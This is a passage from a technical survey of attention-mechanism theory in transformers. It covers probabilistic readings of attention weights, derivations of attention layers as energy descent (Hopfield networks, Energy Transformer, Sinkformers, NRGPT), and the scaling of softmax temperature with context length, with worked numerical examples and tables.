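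The preference for long keys can remain even with a uniform prior over edges. Suppose τ = 1 and the query's own term is −‖q‖²/2, a quadratic form like the one Singh and Buckley use for other mechanisms. For an edge from key j, the total is q·k_j − ‖q‖²/2, which equals −‖q − k_j‖²/2 + ‖k_j‖²/2. This is the Gaussian model again, with a prior proportional to exp(‖k_j‖²/2). All edges are equally likely before we know any of the tokens, but once we know the keys, edges from longer keys are more likely even before we know the query.

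Singh and Buckley acknowledge that their derivation covers the attention computation in a single head, and leave multiple heads and layers as an open problem.

### Averaging values or averaging predictions

When the relevant source word is unknown, a translation model could make a prediction for each candidate word and average the predictions, weighted by how likely each candidate is. Statisticians call this marginalising over the hidden variable. Attention usually averages the candidates' values instead, and makes one prediction from the result. In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) call this usual procedure soft attention and study how much the difference matters.

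Suppose two source words have equal weight and values of 1 and −1. The rest of the network takes a value v and predicts one of three target words by applying softmax to 4v, −4v and 2.

| | Target word A | Target word B | Target word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from v = 1 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| Prediction from v = −1 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.119 |
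| Prediction from the average value, v = 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 |

Soft attention strongly favours C, even though C is a poor choice whichever source word is relevant. Correct posterior weights do not prevent this, as Chedid warned, because the problem comes from the nonlinear step after the average.

There is no gap when one source has all the weight. More generally, Deng and colleagues prove that the gap in any target word's probability is no larger than the maximum curvature of that probability as a function of the weights. Chedid adds that the two procedures agree exactly when each value is already a full list of next-word probabilities and the rest of the network passes the average through unchanged.

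Exact marginalisation requires a separate prediction for every source position, which is slow. Deng and colleagues therefore developed variational attention, which adds a second network during training. This network has access to the correct translation and produces a distribution q over the source positions. Training maximises

E_q[log P(y | J)] − KL(q‖p)

where y is the correct output and p is the main network's own attention distribution. The first term rewards good predictions from the positions that q favours, and the second pulls p and q together. The total never exceeds the log probability that exact marginalisation gives to y, and equals it when q is the true posterior given y. In this setting p is the prior, because the network computes it before the output is known. Whether attention weights count as a prior or a posterior thus depends on which evidence the model includes.

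They tested the methods on German–English translation and on visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about images. In the table, perplexity and log loss both measure how little probability the model gave to the correct output, so lower values are better.

| Training method | Translation perplexity | BLEU | Question log loss | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.76 | 58.93 |
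| Exact marginalisation | 6.34 | 33.29 | 1.69 | 60.33 |
| Variational, all positions | 6.08 | 33.68 | 1.69 | 58.44 |
| Variational, one sampled position | 6.17 | 33.30 | 1.75 | 57.52 |

Variational attention did best at translation, and on a larger English–German dataset it raised BLEU from 24.10 to 24.98. On the image questions it improved the log loss but worsened the score for the answers. Exact marginalisation beat soft attention on all four measures, so averaging the values first does reduce performance, though only modestly in these tests.

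Training a network with soft attention also produces different attention weights from training the corresponding hidden-variable model on the same data. On translation, the weights' average entropy was 1.24 with soft attention and 0.82 with exact marginalisation.

These experiments used recurrent networks. In a transformer, every head in every layer would have its own hidden variable, and exact marginalisation would mean averaging over all combinations of their values. GPT-3 would need thousands of hidden variables for each token. Deng and colleagues were unsure whether their approach could work at such a scale.

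### The Probabilistic Transformer

Most of these derivations start with the attention formula and look for a probability model that fits it. Wu and Tu (2023), in *Probabilistic Transformer*, started with a model of sentence structure and found that the calculations it required resembled a transformer. (The resemblance isn't entirely a coincidence, as they took the idea of several parallel channels from multi-head attention.)

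In this model, each word has a hidden label, which represents its role in the sentence, and a hidden head, another word that it depends on grammatically. A learned table, S, scores how well each label suits each word, and a second learned table, T, scores pairs of labels for words linked by a dependency. The probability of a complete assignment of labels and heads is proportional to the exponential of its total score.

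Wu and Tu approximate the posterior with mean-field inference. This method treats the hidden variables as independent, and repeatedly updates the distribution of each one using the current distributions of the others. Let Q_i be the current probability vector over labels for word i. The updated probability that word j is the head of word i is proportional to

exp(Q_iᵀ T Q_j)

If T is factorised as UVᵀ, then UᵀQ_i acts as a query and VᵀQ_j as a key, and the head probabilities are attention weights. The next update averages over the likely heads, adds the result to the word's original label scores and applies softmax to get a new Q_i. Repeating the two updates is like stacking layers.

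The match is not exact. It requires T to be symmetric, so that the score doesn't depend on which of the two words is the head. In Wu and Tu's model, keys and values share a matrix, as do queries and outputs, and every layer has the same parameters. A word can't attend to itself, and the basic model has no feed-forward network. Wu and Tu warn that their model can't be used directly to interpret or modify transformers, and note that a transformer forced to share its key and value matrices may perform worse. *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling* (2026) nevertheless describes the standard attention and feed-forward block as mathematically equivalent to the mean-field update, which goes well beyond what Wu and Tu showed.

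On small and medium-sized datasets, the Probabilistic Transformer was competitive with an ordinary transformer, usually using a fifth to a half as many parameters. It scored 75.5 at recognising names in text, against 74.0 for the ordinary transformer. It was worse at filling in masked words, with perplexities of 62.9 against 58.4 on one dataset and 123.2 against 101.9 on another, and it fell further behind on larger datasets.

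Kuang, Wu and Tu (2026), in *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer*, have since trained versions with up to 0.4 billion parameters. They tuned the training settings on a model with about 17 million parameters and rescaled the model so that the same settings would work at larger sizes. Their models consistently beat BERT, a standard transformer, at masked-word prediction when both had the same number of parameters.

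This comparison favours the Probabilistic Transformer, because it uses each parameter many times and so does more computation per parameter. The Universal Transformer did better than the Probabilistic Transformer, and it also reuses its parameters across layers but doesn't come from a probability model. The advantage over BERT is therefore weak evidence for the probabilistic design. Kuang and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to parameter sharing, and report that their model trains much more slowly than a standard transformer.

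### When a posterior can be wrong

Any positive weights can be called a posterior if we assume equal priors and set each key's likelihood to its weight, just as almost any formula solves some optimisation problem. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) also writes attention weights as posterior probabilities, but presents this as an interpretive framework and acknowledges that training does not optimise an explicit likelihood for the hidden variable.

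A generative model adds something when it makes testable predictions. The Gaussian model, for example, predicts how queries are distributed. For keys with 64 entries, the standard temperature is 8, so the noise in each query entry should have a variance of 8. If the key entries have a variance of 1, the query entries should have a variance of about 9. A head whose queries and keys had the same variance would contradict the model.

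One could rescue the model by treating the query as a noisy copy of a·k_j, where a is a positive number, with noise variance aσ². The posterior is then proportional to

π_j exp(−a‖k_j‖²/2σ²) exp(q·k_j/σ²)

The last factor hasn't changed, so the same attention weights fit any value of a, provided that the prior changes to match. In the two-key example, setting a = 0.1 changes the implied prior from 0.182 and 0.818 to about 0.463 and 0.537. We therefore can't infer from the weights alone how strongly a head's prior favours long keys. The queries can help to determine a, which would have to be about 0.12 if queries and keys both had a variance of 1. A researcher could then check whether a head's queries cluster around shrunken copies of its keys.

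Another test is whether the probabilities are calibrated. If a head's weights are posterior probabilities for what a pronoun refers to, candidates with a weight of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. The test requires knowing the correct referents and knowing that the head's hidden variable is the pronoun's referent.

Experimenters can avoid both difficulties by generating the data themselves. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, give a network a set of clean vectors, all of the same length, followed by a noisy version of a new vector from the same distribution. The network must recover the new vector. Because they know how the data arose, they can calculate the lowest average error that any method could achieve and compare trained one-layer transformers with it. They also prove that softmax attention, with the noise variance as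 its temperature, approaches the exact posterior mean as the number of clean vectors grows. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) likewise connects softmax to a hidden-variable posterior only in the limit of long sequences.

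## Derivations of attention layers as steps that lower an energy

The derivations so far hold the token vectors fixed and explain the weights. Each layer also changes the vectors, and the next layer computes new queries, keys and values from the changed vectors. Several groups have tried to show that these changes lower an energy.

### A memory network with the same update

The best-known result concerns Hopfield networks, the models of memory that recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy by descending an energy. The early versions, from 1982, used binary patterns. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer and colleagues let the entries take any value. If the stored patterns are x_1, …, x_n and the current state is ξ, their energy is, apart from constants,

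E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x_j·ξ)

The second term subtracts the log-sum-exp potential φ from the transport derivation, with scores x_j·ξ and β = 1/τ. It rewards a state that lines up with at least one pattern, and the first term stops the state from growing without limit. The derivative of φ with respect to each score is the softmax weight p_j, so the gradient of E is ξ − Σ_j p_j x_j. A gradient step of size η gives

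ξ_new = (1 − η)ξ + η Σ_j p_j x_j

With η = 1 the old state cancels, and the new state is the softmax average of the stored patterns.

In general, a gradient step of that size can overshoot. Ramsauer and colleagues rule this out with the concave–convex procedure. The second term of E is concave, so its tangent plane at the current state lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with that plane gives a simpler function that equals E at the current state and is never below it. This function has its minimum at Σ_j p_j x_j, so moving there cannot raise E. The step lowers E by at least half the squared distance moved.

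Suppose two patterns are stored on a line, at 1 and −1, with β = 2 and a starting state of 0.5. The attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the state moves to 0.762 and the energy falls from −0.438 to −0.495. The next two steps reach 0.909 and 0.949, and the state settles at about 0.958, close to the stored pattern at 1. With β = 0.5, the state instead shrinks to 0, the average of the two patterns. In larger networks, the state can also settle at the average of a group of similar patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups. But this finding describes the attention weights, and it could hold whether or not any energy falls.

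A transformer runs each layer only once, so the accuracy of a single update matters. "Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proves that the error after one update shrinks exponentially as the retrieved pattern becomes better separated from the others. The number of random patterns the network can store also grows exponentially with the dimension, but in the two cases the paper works out, the guarantee covers only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75.

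The update gives attention when ξ is a query, the patterns are the keys, and β = 1/√d_k. It returns an average of the keys, which a further matrix turns into the head's output. The derivation covers one head, requires the keys to stay fixed, and makes each value a linear function of its key. The update also replaces the old state, whereas a transformer adds the head's output to the token vector.

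The residual connection is the easiest of these differences to accommodate. Without the term ½‖ξ‖², a gradient step gives ξ + η Σ_j p_j x_j, which has the additive form of a residual connection. The remaining energy, −φ, is concave in ξ, so a gradient step of any size lowers it. But −φ may have no minimum, because lengthening ξ can keep lowering it, so something else, such as layer normalisation, has to control the length of ξ.

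The condition on the values is harder to avoid. The score between token i's query and token j's key is x_i·Mx_j, where M combines the query and key matrices. A head adds Σ_j p_ij V x_j to token i, where V combines the value and output matrices and p_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. The gradient of x_i·Mx_j with respect to x_i is Mx_j, so a plain gradient step adds a weighted average of the vectors Mx_j. Attention matches this step only if V is a positive multiple of M. Almost every derivation below needs some version of this condition, and ordinary training does not enforce it.

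### When the keys move as well

In self-attention, the stored patterns are themselves tokens, and the layer updates them all at once, which can raise the energy even when V = M.

Suppose there are two tokens, both at (1, −1), and each attends only to the other. Let M have rows (1, 2) and (−2, −1). With only one key, a token's energy is minus its score, which is 0 at the start. A step of size 0.1 takes a token to (0.9, −1.1). If only one token takes this step, its energy falls to −0.2, but if both do, the energy of each rises to 0.4.

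*Energy Transformer* avoids this by adding up the energies of all the tokens and following the gradient of the total. Each token appears in the total as a query, in its own energy, and as a key, in the energies of other tokens. For a single head, leaving out layer normalisation, the change in x_i is therefore proportional to

Σ_j p_ij Mx_j + Σ_j p_ji Mᵀx_j

The first sum is ordinary attention with V = M. The second, which ordinary attention lacks, depends on which tokens attend to token i. In the example, the full update moves both tokens to (1.2, −0.8), and the energy of each falls to −0.8.

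The rest of the design follows from the same requirement. There is no separate value matrix. A Hopfield network replaces the feed-forward network and runs in parallel with attention. It uses one matrix and its transpose where a transformer would learn two matrices. A single block, applied repeatedly, replaces the usual stack of different layers. Hoover and colleagues prove that, with layer normalisation included, the total energy never rises if the tokens move continuously. In practice the model takes finite steps, for example 12 to fill in images with half of their patches hidden.

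### Tokens as a cloud of particles

Other researchers treat the tokens as particles and study how they move as a group. They assume a very deep network in which every layer has the same weights and moves the tokens only slightly, so the movement becomes a smooth flow.

Defining the steepest way down an energy requires a distance between clouds. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the ordinary transport problem of moving one cloud onto another while minimising the average squared distance travelled. A Wasserstein gradient flow changes the cloud in the direction that lowers the energy fastest for a given amount of movement, as measured by this distance. Such flows are well studied. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces a decade of research linking sampling to optimisation back to the discovery that a popular random sampling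 method follows a Wasserstein gradient flow with KL divergence as the energy.

Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, worked out when attention is a Wasserstein gradient flow. They considered one head with no feed-forward network, and assumed that M is symmetric and V = −M. Attention is then such a flow if the layer uses the exponentials exp(x_i·Mx_j) without normalising them, or if Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales them into a doubly stochastic matrix. They proved that it is not one under softmax, which normalises only the rows.

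The obstacle is that attention weights are not symmetric. Suppose two tokens lie on a line at 1 and 2, with M = 1 and τ = 1. The score between them is 2 in both directions, but the token at 1 attends to the token at 2 with weight 0.731, while the weight in the other direction is only 0.119 because the token at 2 has a score of 4 with itself. In a flow down a single energy of this type, the two weights would have to be equal. Normalising the scores with Sinkhorn's algorithm makes both weights 0.378.

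Sander and colleagues also studied the limit of infinitely many tokens and a temperature approaching zero. Once they subtract a term that would otherwise dominate, the doubly stochastic version follows the heat equation, so the tokens spread out. For a version of softmax attention based on squared distances, the limiting equation is nonlinear, and how tokens move in one place depends on their density elsewhere. The spreading comes from the minus sign in V = −M, and the opposite sign tends to pull tokens together. Besides the theorem, they had an empirical reason to change the normalisation, because their trained models did slightly better than ordinary transformers on several tasks.

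### Symmetry conditions and clustering

The negative result for softmax depends on measuring movement by the Wasserstein distance. Consider the energy −H, where

H = (1/2β) Σ_ij exp(β x_i·Mx_j)

If M is symmetric, the gradient of H with respect to x_i is Z_i Σ_j p_ij Mx_j, where Z_i is the denominator of token i's softmax. When V = M, softmax attention therefore moves each token along this gradient divided by Z_i. The division changes the token's speed but not its direction, so the energy −H always falls, even though the tokens don't follow the steepest Wasserstein path. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) describes these dynamics as a gradient flow in a metric that depends on the current state.

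Other papers give similar conditions. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) interprets attention on normalised tokens as a Wasserstein-type flow. Bethencourt de León and Holm state that this interpretation requires a symmetric M and a value matrix compatible with M. For exponential attention, *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) gives the conditions as a symmetric M and V = cM for some number c, and notes that practical models need not satisfy them.

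*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measured how symmetric M is in many pretrained models. M was noticeably more symmetric in encoder-only models such as BERT, where every token can attend to the whole text, than in decoder-only models such as GPT, where tokens attend only to earlier ones. The symmetry condition therefore fits the usual design for text generation less well. Even if M were perfectly symmetric, V would still have to be a multiple of M.

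Without these conditions, there may be no energy. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) shows that for some weight matrices no function of the tokens falls steadily along every path, so the movement isn't a gradient flow in any metric. For example, if the tokens all start at the same point on a circle and V turns every vector by 90 degrees, they travel round the circle together and return to where they began. Any function of the tokens then returns to its starting value, so it can't have fallen all the way round.

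The best-known results about these flows, by Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, concern clustering. According to *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, tokens on a sphere cluster over time if V is the identity matrix, whatever the query and key matrices are. This is easiest to see when all the tokens start close together. Each one moves towards a weighted average of them all, so the region that contains them shrinks. If attention is sharp and the tokens start far apart, they can form several long-lasting clusters. Because the result holds for any query and key matrices, it doesn't depend on the symmetry that the energy requires. Clustering in a trained model would therefore be poor evidence that its layers lower this energy.

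Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, treats layers as discrete steps instead of a continuous flow. The main outcome is consensus, in which all the tokens align with the principal eigenvector of the value matrix, or of a corresponding matrix when there are several heads. With one head, the tokens can also split into two opposing groups. Altafini reports that the learned matrices of a real transformer confirm this behaviour. However, a working language model can't end in consensus, because identical vectors would give the same next-token prediction at every position. The theory omits the feed-forward networks and describes what happens as the number of layers grows without limit, while a real model has a fixed number.

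### Energies for language models

*Energy Transformer* is also hard to combine with a causal mask. The extra term in its update for token i depends on the tokens that attend to token i, which are later tokens that the mask is meant to hide. Without this term, the total energy is no longer guaranteed to fall. Recent work on language models therefore tends to give each token its own energy.

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, consider a token z that interacts with other tokens h_j, which stay fixed. Their energy is

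F(z) = −τ log Σ_j exp(−‖z − Wh_j‖²/2τ)

where W is a learned matrix. Up to a constant, this is −τ times the log density of a Gaussian mixture centred on the vectors Wh_j, so lowering F moves z to where such a mixture would be more likely to produce it. If z and all the Wh_j have the same length, the mixture again gives softmax weights, and one attention step is a gradient step on F, provided that M = W and V is a positive multiple of W. With several heads, all the queries and keys must have the same length, and each head needs its own match between V and M.

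Ren and colleagues support their assumption by noting that some large models normalise their queries and keys. They also show that when the lengths vary up to some limit, attention lowers an upper bound on F, though F itself may not fall.

They also used the framework to design new layers, replacing plain gradient descent with faster optimisation methods. In models with 30 to 160 million parameters, trained on a small text collection, adding momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, made training converge faster at every size. A version based on Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the energy, did worse than standard attention, but a simplified form matched it or did slightly better. The momentum results are promising for design but provide little evidence about whether the energy explains the improvement. The momentum models kept freely learned value and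 output matrices, so their updates were not in general gradients of F, and the momentum also ran through the feed-forward layers.

In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu and colleagues build the condition on V into the layer. They share one matrix between keys and values and another between queries and outputs, which makes V equal to M in every head. Each token's energy is −φ, summed over heads, with the token vectors that entered the layer held fixed. The layer takes one gradient step for each token. Because −φ is concave, the plain step is certain to lower each token's energy. This guarantee covers only a single layer, since the next layer has different weights and different fixed vectors, and so a different energy.

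A similar argument covers the gated feed-forward networks in current models if two of their three matrices are shared. The rotary embeddings that many models use for position information are harder to fit into this argument. They rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which would make the shared matrices depend on the positions of both the query and the key. Xu and colleagues therefore used ALiBi-style distance penalties instead.

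In models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters, the shared attention layers had about half as many parameters as those of Llama, a standard transformer, and perplexity was only slightly worse. Taking two gradient steps per layer improved the results, and some of these attention layers then beat the Llama baseline. Applying the same layer twice brought little or no gain, which suggests that holding the other tokens fixed between steps matters. Three or more steps gave no consistent further improvement. A model built entirely from the new attention and feed-forward layers had fewer parameters than Llama and performed about as well.

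*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) applies the same block at every step, which keeps one energy for the whole network. Each token's energy depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first token therefore moves down its own energy until it settles, unaffected by later tokens. The second token's energy may rise while the first is still moving, but must fall once the first has settled. The same argument applies to each later token in turn.

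In this model V is proportional to ηM, where the matrix η sets the size and direction of the steps. The proof requires η to be a positive multiple of the diagonal matrix of scales in layer normalisation. Dehmamy and colleagues acknowledge that the settings that guarantee descent don't necessarily give the best models. They tracked the energy in a model that met this condition as it took 30 steps on nested arithmetic problems. Every run ended with lower energy than it started with, though individual tokens' energies went up and down.

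On ordinary web text, they compared three models of the same width:

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 124 million | 2.921 |
| GPT that repeats one layer | 85 million | 3.454 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.467 |

NRGPT did much worse than the standard model, but the GPT that repeats one layer did almost as badly, and the difference between these two is smaller than the variation between training runs. Using the same weights at every step therefore makes the model much worse, while the further restrictions in NRGPT seem to do little further harm.

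### Weights that relax towards softmax

All these models compute the attention weights immediately from the current tokens. Bethencourt de León and Holm, in work from November 2026, instead let the weights change over time. The weights move down the objective J from the transport derivation, using the geometry of the Fisher information matrix. If u_j is the logarithm of an unnormalised weight, this gives

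du_j/dt = γ(s_j − τu_j)

where γ sets the speed. When the tokens are fixed, the log of the ratio between any two weights approaches its softmax value, and the remaining error shrinks as exp(−γτt).

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, with τ = γ = 1, and the weights start out equal. At t = 0.693, when half of the error remains, the weights are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, which are the softmax weights for a temperature of 2. In general, weights that start equal pass through the softmax weights for every temperature above τ as they approach those for τ.

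When the tokens move, the weights lag behind. They equal the softmax of an average of past scores in which older scores count for less. If the log-ratios given by the softmax of the current scores change at a rate of at most L, the weights' log-ratios eventually lag behind them by at most about L/(γτ).

Bethencourt de León and Holm also let the tokens respond to the weights. Each token has momentum, and the force on it has the same two parts as in *Energy Transformer*, one from its role as a query and one from its role as a key. The sum of J and the kinetic energy never rises, and M does not have to be symmetric. J itself can still rise, because the tokens can gain potential energy as they slow down.

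The value matrix plays no part in this version. The paper gives another in which the attention output exactly determines how the tokens move, but its energy includes an extra momentum variable for each token, and this variable also changes the attention scores. An ordinary transformer has neither this variable nor any memory of earlier attention weights. The theory covers one unmasked head with fixed parameters, and the paper leaves numerical simulations to future work. The theory is better understood as a proposal for a new kind of model than as an account of existing ones.

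### Which conditions a trained transformer meets

An ordinary trained transformer does not meet all the conditions for any of these derivations. It could still lower some energy on real text, which is one reason to measure how tokens move from layer to layer. In the table, M is the query–key matrix and V is the value–output matrix, as above.

| Derivation | Main conditions | Does an ordinary trained transformer meet them? |
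|---|---|---|
| *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* | Fixed keys; one head; values tied to keys; new state replaces the old | Keys are fixed only within a layer; values are free, and the layer adds its output |
| *Energy Transformer* | Extra term for each token's role as a key; V = M; one repeated block; small steps; no causal mask | No; some models have no mask, but none has the extra term |
| Sander and colleagues | Doubly stochastic weights; symmetric M; V = −M; same weights in every layer; tiny steps; no feed-forward network | No |
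| *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* | Softmax weights; symmetric M matched to V; tokens on a sphere; same weights in every layer; tiny steps | Softmax yes; normalisation keeps tokens roughly on a sphere; the rest no |
| Ren and colleagues | Queries and keys of equal length; V a positive multiple of M in each head; other tokens fixed | Lengths roughly equal in models that normalise queries and keys; V no |
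| *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* | V = M through shared matrices; other tokens fixed during the step; no rotary embeddings | Other tokens are fixed during the step; V is free, and many models use rotary embeddings |
| Dehmamy and colleagues | One repeated block; V proportional to ηM, with η restricted; enough steps for earlier tokens to settle | Causal mask yes; the rest no |
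| Bethencourt de León and Holm | Weights that remember earlier scores; an extra momentum variable for each token; one unmasked head | No |

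## Theory of the softmax temperature and the length of the context

None of these derivations determines the temperature. The transport proof holds for any positive τ, and τ is a free parameter in the Gaussian and Hopfield derivations. The choice matters in practice, especially when a model trained on short texts has to handle long ones.

### The price of entropy

In the transport problem, one nat of entropy is worth τ points of average score. At a low temperature, entropy is worth little and softmax gives it up for a higher score. For the running example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

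| τ | Weights | Average score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.851 | 0.441 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.320 | 1.020 |

Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy by 0.391 nats and raises the average score by 0.276 points, or about 0.70 points per nat. Raising τ from 1 to 2 increases the entropy and lowers the average score by about 1.36 points per nat. Each of these average rates lies between the starting and ending temperatures because the instantaneous rate at any temperature equals τ.

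Doubling every score has the same effect on the weights as halving τ. A network can therefore change its effective temperature during training by scaling its query and key matrices up or down, and each head can settle at a different value. The τ in the formula mainly determines the effective temperature at the start of training.

### Why the original transformer divides by √d_k

Vaswani and colleagues justified dividing by √d_k with a statistical argument. Suppose the entries of the query and the key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two such entries also has mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the sum of d_k such products, so it has variance d_k and standard deviation √d_k. Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1, however long the keys are.

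When d_k is 64, the unscaled scores of two keys typically differ by about 11.3, which would give one key about 80,000 times the weight of the other. After scaling, the ratio is about 4. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme weights slow training by making the softmax gradients very small. The gradient formula supports this. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is p_j(1 − p_j)/τ. For the first key in the example, this is 0.223 at τ = 1 and 0.0005 at τ = 0.1.

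Dividing the scores by √d_k is a convention based on how random vectors behave. It does not follow from the transport problem, which contains neither d_k nor any assumption about the entries of queries and keys. The choice of 1 as the standard deviation is also arbitrary. The independence assumption describes a network before training. Training aligns queries with relevant keys, and a query identical to its key would have a score of about d_k, which is still 8 after scaling when d_k is 64.

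Other temperatures can work better. In *Continuum Attention* (2026), small language models with a new attention operator outperformed those with ordinary softmax when both started at an effective temperature of 1. Softmax with a temperature fixed at 0.30 outperformed that version of the new operator at both context lengths tested, but the new operator did better again when it also used 0.30. Comparisons between attention formulas can therefore be misleading if their temperatures differ.

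### How extra keys dilute attention

Suppose one key has a scaled score Δ above those of n − 1 rivals, which are all equal. Its weight is

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 5, each of the other keys gets 1/148 of the best key's weight. The best key therefore has about half the total weight at n = 149, but 0.15% at n = 100,000. Keeping half the weight on the best key requires Δ = log(n − 1), which is 11.5 for n = 100,000.

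The transport problem helps explain why. With τ = 1, putting all the weight on the best key gains Δ points of score over spreading it evenly among the rivals, but spreading it gains log(n − 1) nats of entropy. The entropy gain grows with each added key, while the score gain stays the same.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this attention fading, and shows that the largest weight must approach zero as the context grows if the scaled scores stay within a fixed range. The scores of a trained transformer with layer normalisation stay within such a range, because its matrices are fixed and its token vectors have limited length. A long enough context will therefore dilute the attention of any head that uses plain softmax over all the tokens.

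Whether this is a fault depends on what the head is for. If the weights are posterior probabilities, it may be correct. When 100,000 candidates are equally likely beforehand and the evidence is 148 times more likely under one of them than under any other, the posterior probability of that candidate is 0.15%. But a head that has to copy one number from a long document needs most of its weight on that number.

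Nakanishi's remedy is to multiply the scaled scores by s log n, where s is a learned number for each head. The rivals' combined weight, relative to the best key's, is then about n^(1 − sΔ). It shrinks as the context grows if Δ is above 1/s, and grows if Δ is below 1/s. With s = 0.2, the multiplier is about 1 at n = 149, and the best key gets these weights:

| Lead Δ before multiplying | n = 149 | n = 100,000, plain softmax | n = 100,000, with the multiplier |
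|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 0.05% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.15% | 50% |
| 6 | 73% | 0.40% | 91% |

### Critical scaling laws

Attention can also become too sharp. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes this as entropy collapse, in which each query attends to a small, frozen set of tokens whatever the input. In the opposite failure, rank collapse, an attention layer maps all the tokens to the same vector. The paper identifies the regions where each failure occurs in a 60-layer BERT, and models that start in either region fail to train. A head that copies a number should have low entropy, which is harmful only when the choice of token no longer responds to the input.

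Theorists therefore look for a critical scaling, the rate at which the inverse temperature β must grow with n to avoid both failures. They have found several rates because they make different assumptions about the competing tokens.

*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) obtains log n from a geometric model in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, and each normalised token is its own query, key and value. A token scores 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, so the gap between the two scores is 1 − ρ however many tokens there are. With β = γ log n, the critical value of γ is 1/(1 − ρ).

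If ρ is 0.5, the critical γ is 2. Below it, as n grows, a layer without a residual connection makes all the tokens point in the same direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer changes no directions. At exactly 2, the similarity between tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A residual connection prevents complete collapse in one step, but the tokens still move closer together. Chen and colleagues prove that the log n rate also holds when the similarities vary within a fixed range. Under further conditions, there is an intermediate range of γ in which each token attends mainly to a small group of similar tokens.

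They find the same transition in the gradients that pass back through the attention layer. Without the residual connection, the gradients vanish below the critical value and keep their size above it. But gradients that keep their size are weak evidence that attention is useful, because above the critical value the layer passes each token straight through.

For independent Gaussian scores, the rate is √log n, by an argument that Chen and colleagues sketch for comparison. The highest of n standard Gaussian scores is roughly √(2 log n), and its lead over the next is roughly the reciprocal of that, or about 0.3 among 1,000 scores and 0.2 among a million. To keep the ratio between the top few weights steady, β must therefore grow in proportion to √log n. This is slower than log n because the highest scores also pull away from the bulk as n grows, so β doesn't have to grow as much to keep weight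 on them. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* reaches the same rate for correlated Gaussian scores, using a heuristic method from statistical physics.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixes a query direction and scatters n keys at random over a sphere in d dimensions. As n grows, more keys fall very close to the query. Softmax with inverse temperature β gives comparable weights to keys whose scores lie within about 1/β of each other. Near the query, these keys lie in a patch of radius about β^(−1/2). The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the patch contains about nβ^(−(d−1)/2) keys. For this number to stay constant, β must grow like n^(2/(d−1)).

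At this rate, a few of the nearest keys share the weight. If β grows faster, the nearest key gets all the weight. If β grows more slowly, each weight vanishes, but the output can still be informative because it becomes an average over the query's neighbourhood. If the value matrix is the identity and β grows slowly enough, a layer moves the query towards regions where tokens are denser. This is a step of a Wasserstein gradient flow, like those in the energy derivations.

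The following table compares how much β would have to grow as the context goes from 1,000 to a million tokens.

| Assumption about the scores | Critical rate | Growth in β |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian scores | √log n | 1.41 times |
| Fixed gaps between the top score and its rivals | log n | 2 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | n^(1/2) | 31.6 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 64 | n^(2/63) | 1.25 times |

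A power of n eventually overtakes any power of log n, but at d = 64 that happens far beyond any practical context length. The relevant d also depends on the space the keys occupy, which may have far fewer dimensions than the vectors have entries. Bruno and colleagues point out that the laws do not contradict one another, since each describes a different geometry of scores.

### Counting close rivals

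Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace these assumptions with a count that anyone can make on a given set of scores. Let N(t) be the number of keys whose scores lie within t of the maximum, including the top key. They define

Λ = the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, N is 2 at a gap of 1 and 3 at a gap of 2. The two ratios are 0.693 and 0.549, so Λ is 0.693. At β = 0.693, the weights are in the proportions 4, 2 and 1.

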